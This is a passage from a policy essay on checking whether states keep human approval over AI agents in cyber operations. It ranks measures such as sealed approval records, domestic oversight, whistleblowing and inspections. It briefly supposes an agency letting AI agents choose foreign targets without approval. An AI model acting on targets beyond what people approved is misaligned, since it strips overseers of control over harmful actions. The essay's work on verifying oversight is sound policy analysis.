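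Whistleblowers are better suited to exposing a policy than a single operation. One unapproved intrusion may involve only three people, but if an agency routinely lets AI agents choose foreign targets, engineers, operators and lawyers will know about it for years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that physical inspections can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. That is realistic for data centres, but inspecting a cyber command could reveal the access to foreign networks that its operations depend on.

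### Ranking the measures

The table starts with the cheapest measure, counting political costs and lost secrecy as well as money.

| Measure | Cost | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Timing replies | Almost nothing for whoever receives the reply | That nobody approved a particular action in response to the attack; never that somebody did |
| Leaders' statement | Very low | Only that the leaders accepted the principle |
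| Published doctrine | Low | That the rules require approval |
| Hotline | Low | Nothing by itself, but it speeds up explanations |
| Protected whistleblowing | Low to moderate | That an agency routinely breaks the rule, if somebody speaks up |
| Domestic oversight with published figures | Moderate | Requirement, approval and some evidence of judgement, to anyone who trusts the overseer |
| Sealed approval records | Cheap to run, but costly in secrecy | That an approval file existed before a particular action |
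| Foreign inspections and special chips | Very high | How the inspected machines behave, and nothing about others |

Domestic oversight proves the most, and is the only measure that regularly tests whether officers exercise judgement. Sealed records come second, because only they give a foreign government evidence of approval in a particular case. A state should introduce the two together. The overseer could hold the hashes for the first year, while the agency learns how much an opened record reveals. The state could then start publishing the hashes and offer its allies a trial inquiry into an operation on one of their servers.
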